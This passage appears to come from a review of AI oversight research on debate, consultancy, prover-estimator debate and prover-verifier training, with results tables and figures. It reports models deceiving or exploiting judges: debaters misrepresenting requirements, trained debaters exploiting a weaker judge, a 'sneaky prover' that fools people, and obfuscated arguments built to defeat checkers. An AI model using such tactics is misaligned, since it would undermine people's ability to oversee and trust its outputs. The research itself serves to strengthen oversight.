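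Other evidence favours mixing different models. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that doing so consistently improved existing discussion methods. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, paired models that looked for mistakes in other models' responses. They calculated that if each pair always followed whichever member was right, it would make between 18% and 77% fewer errors than its better member alone, depending on the pair and the task.

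So different models do catch different faults, but their knowledge is hard to use because a discussion that aims at agreement tends to discard it. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of discussion between two models did better than the stronger model alone when the two were about equally good, but not when one was much weaker.

### Judged debate with people and models as judges

Early tests of judged debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, and AI judges 76%. With access to neither the debate nor the story, human judges scored 60% and AI judges 48%.

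Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended this to mathematics, coding and other tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using only AI judges. Debate helped most when the debaters again had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The conditions for exposing a fault are fairly easy to meet when there is a hidden text, because a debater can quote the sentence that contradicts its opponent. They are harder to meet when the fault is a subtle error in a proof, because the debater has no such sentence to quote.

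Both studies also compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments so far, judges are less accurate under consultancy when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this assignment can make consultancy look worse than it is, since a model would not choose to defend many of those answers.

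*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without giving the debaters hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in a pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Across five experiments, 507 people judged the debates. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a wrong one.

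People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a single consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate helped, but people still did not do much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

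Debate had mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. These models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so there were far fewer errors to correct than with people, and more correct answers that a persuasive opponent could overturn. Testing the models on questions they usually get wrong would allow a fairer comparison with people.

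Several judges can help if their errors differ. A weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. When copies of one model deliberated, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. This pattern fits the expectation that extra judges help less when they miss the same faults, and it fits better than the results on mixed discussion groups do.

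### How competition can mislead the judge

Chen and colleagues also tested competitive debate as a way to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses. One debater argued that a response contained a mistake, the other argued that it did not, and the judge was the same model as one of the debaters. They compared this with discussion aimed at reaching agreement and with their own method, in which the debaters supply missing evidence and concede valid points.

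The table shows F2 scores, which range from 0 to 100. F2 combines the share of real mistakes found with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to finding mistakes. The first model in each pair also judged the competitive debates.

| Models | Better model alone | Agreement-seeking | Competitive | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 85.0 | 56.4 | 86.3 |
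| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 82.2 | 75.0 | 34.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 81.7 | 78.6 | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 57.0 | 84.7 |

Competition did worse than the better single model in every row. Because debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, the judge overlooked many real mistakes. Swapping the two models' roles changed the competitive score by more than 20 points in the first two rows, so the score depended heavily on which model judged.

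F2 penalizes false alarms only lightly. If half of the responses contained a mistake, a critic that flagged every response would score 83, about as high as the best single models here. Part of the fall under competition could therefore come from the judge flagging fewer responses. But competition also lowered F1, which gives equal weight to finding mistakes and avoiding false alarms, so less flagging doesn't fully explain the fall.

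The competitive debates took place even when both models had initially reached the same verdict, so one model had to deny a mistake that both had spotted. Skipping the debate in these cases raised the competitive scores, but they stayed below those of the collaborative method for every pair of models.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If the debaters' arguments have no connection with the truth, a sensible judge will ignore them, and neither debater then gains by saying anything informative. No one has a reason to change, so competition alone can't guarantee that a debate improves the verdict. The researchers accept that debates can also reach a better equilibrium, as in the studies by Khan and Kenton.

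The proof that collaboration is better makes an uneven comparison between the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the two alternatives. It also assumes that collaborating debaters try to inform the judge. That may be reasonable for models that only make mistakes, but judged debate is meant to work even if a model tries to mislead.

Forced opposition also performed badly when Li and colleagues tested a method that required a model to act as devil's advocate. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 38.2% on text questions, compared with 51.0% for a single direct answer and 53.9% for ordinary discussion. The gap was smaller for stronger models.

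Most of these experiments prompted existing models to debate without training them on the verdicts. Training could make debaters better at finding real faults or better at misleading the judge, and early results are mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study that used a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They credit another study with the first evidence that training through debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores.

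### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to say where. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor.

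Exactly one part is false. The opponent can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, but to find the false part it would have to locate a factor, which can be infeasible for numbers this large. If it challenges one range at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the right one. The dishonest debater doesn't know which part is false either, so it can't reveal the location.

The judge could run the same quick test here, but most questions have no such shortcut. The judge also can't reject every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because a correct one looks the same. In terms of the four conditions, the opponent has detected the fault but can't explain it. The method of halving a calculation also fails, because the honest debater doesn't know which half to pursue.

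Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and states whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

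In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99% chance of containing no divisor. If the ranges were independent, the probability that none of the 100 contains a divisor would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore cast serious doubt on the claim without locating the flaw. The prover hasn't identified which range contains the divisor, so it can't tell which estimate to challenge. If a challenge is scored like a bet at the estimator's odds, no challenge has a positive expected gain for the prover.

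The same strategy can defeat a correct claim. If all 100 parts are true but the prover can't justify more than 99% confidence in any of them, the claim as a whole gets a probability of only 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that correct claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates are slightly off. For example, a conclusion that requires only 50 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to be true is stable, because lowering each estimate from 99% to 95% hardly affects it. They proved that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

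We don't yet know how many important claims have stable arguments. A mathematical proof often depends on every step, while a historical or scientific conclusion may rest on many separate pieces of evidence. The protocol also doesn't remove errors that the prover and estimator share. If both wrongly treat a step as certain, the estimator gives it a probability near 100% and the prover has no reason to challenge it. An error by the person who judges the final claim can also decide the debate.

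### Retraining a verifier against a deceptive prover

Prover-verifier training changes the critic instead of the rules of the debate. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models on grade-school math problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to write solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. The helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover earned it for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

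After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions that included the sneaky prover's. A trick that worked in one round became a training example for the next, much as Bukharin and colleagues used an attacker's answers to train a reward model. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

People with little time also found it easier to check the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. Developers can discard the sneaky prover after training, but releasing it would be dangerous.

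The known answers give this method an advantage over a debate between two similar models. If the prover and the verifier share a misconception that leads to a wrong result, the answer key marks the solution as incorrect and the verifier learns from it, without an opponent having to notice the misconception. But a solution that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning counts as correct, so the verifier may learn to accept that reasoning.

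The verifier also learns only from the tricks the sneaky prover produces during training, so it gets no examples of deceptive solutions too unusual for the prover to write. And the method needs an answer key, which is missing for many of the questions on which people most want a critic's help. A verifier trained on problems with known answers might also work on those questions, but success on grade-school mathematics is weak evidence that it would.
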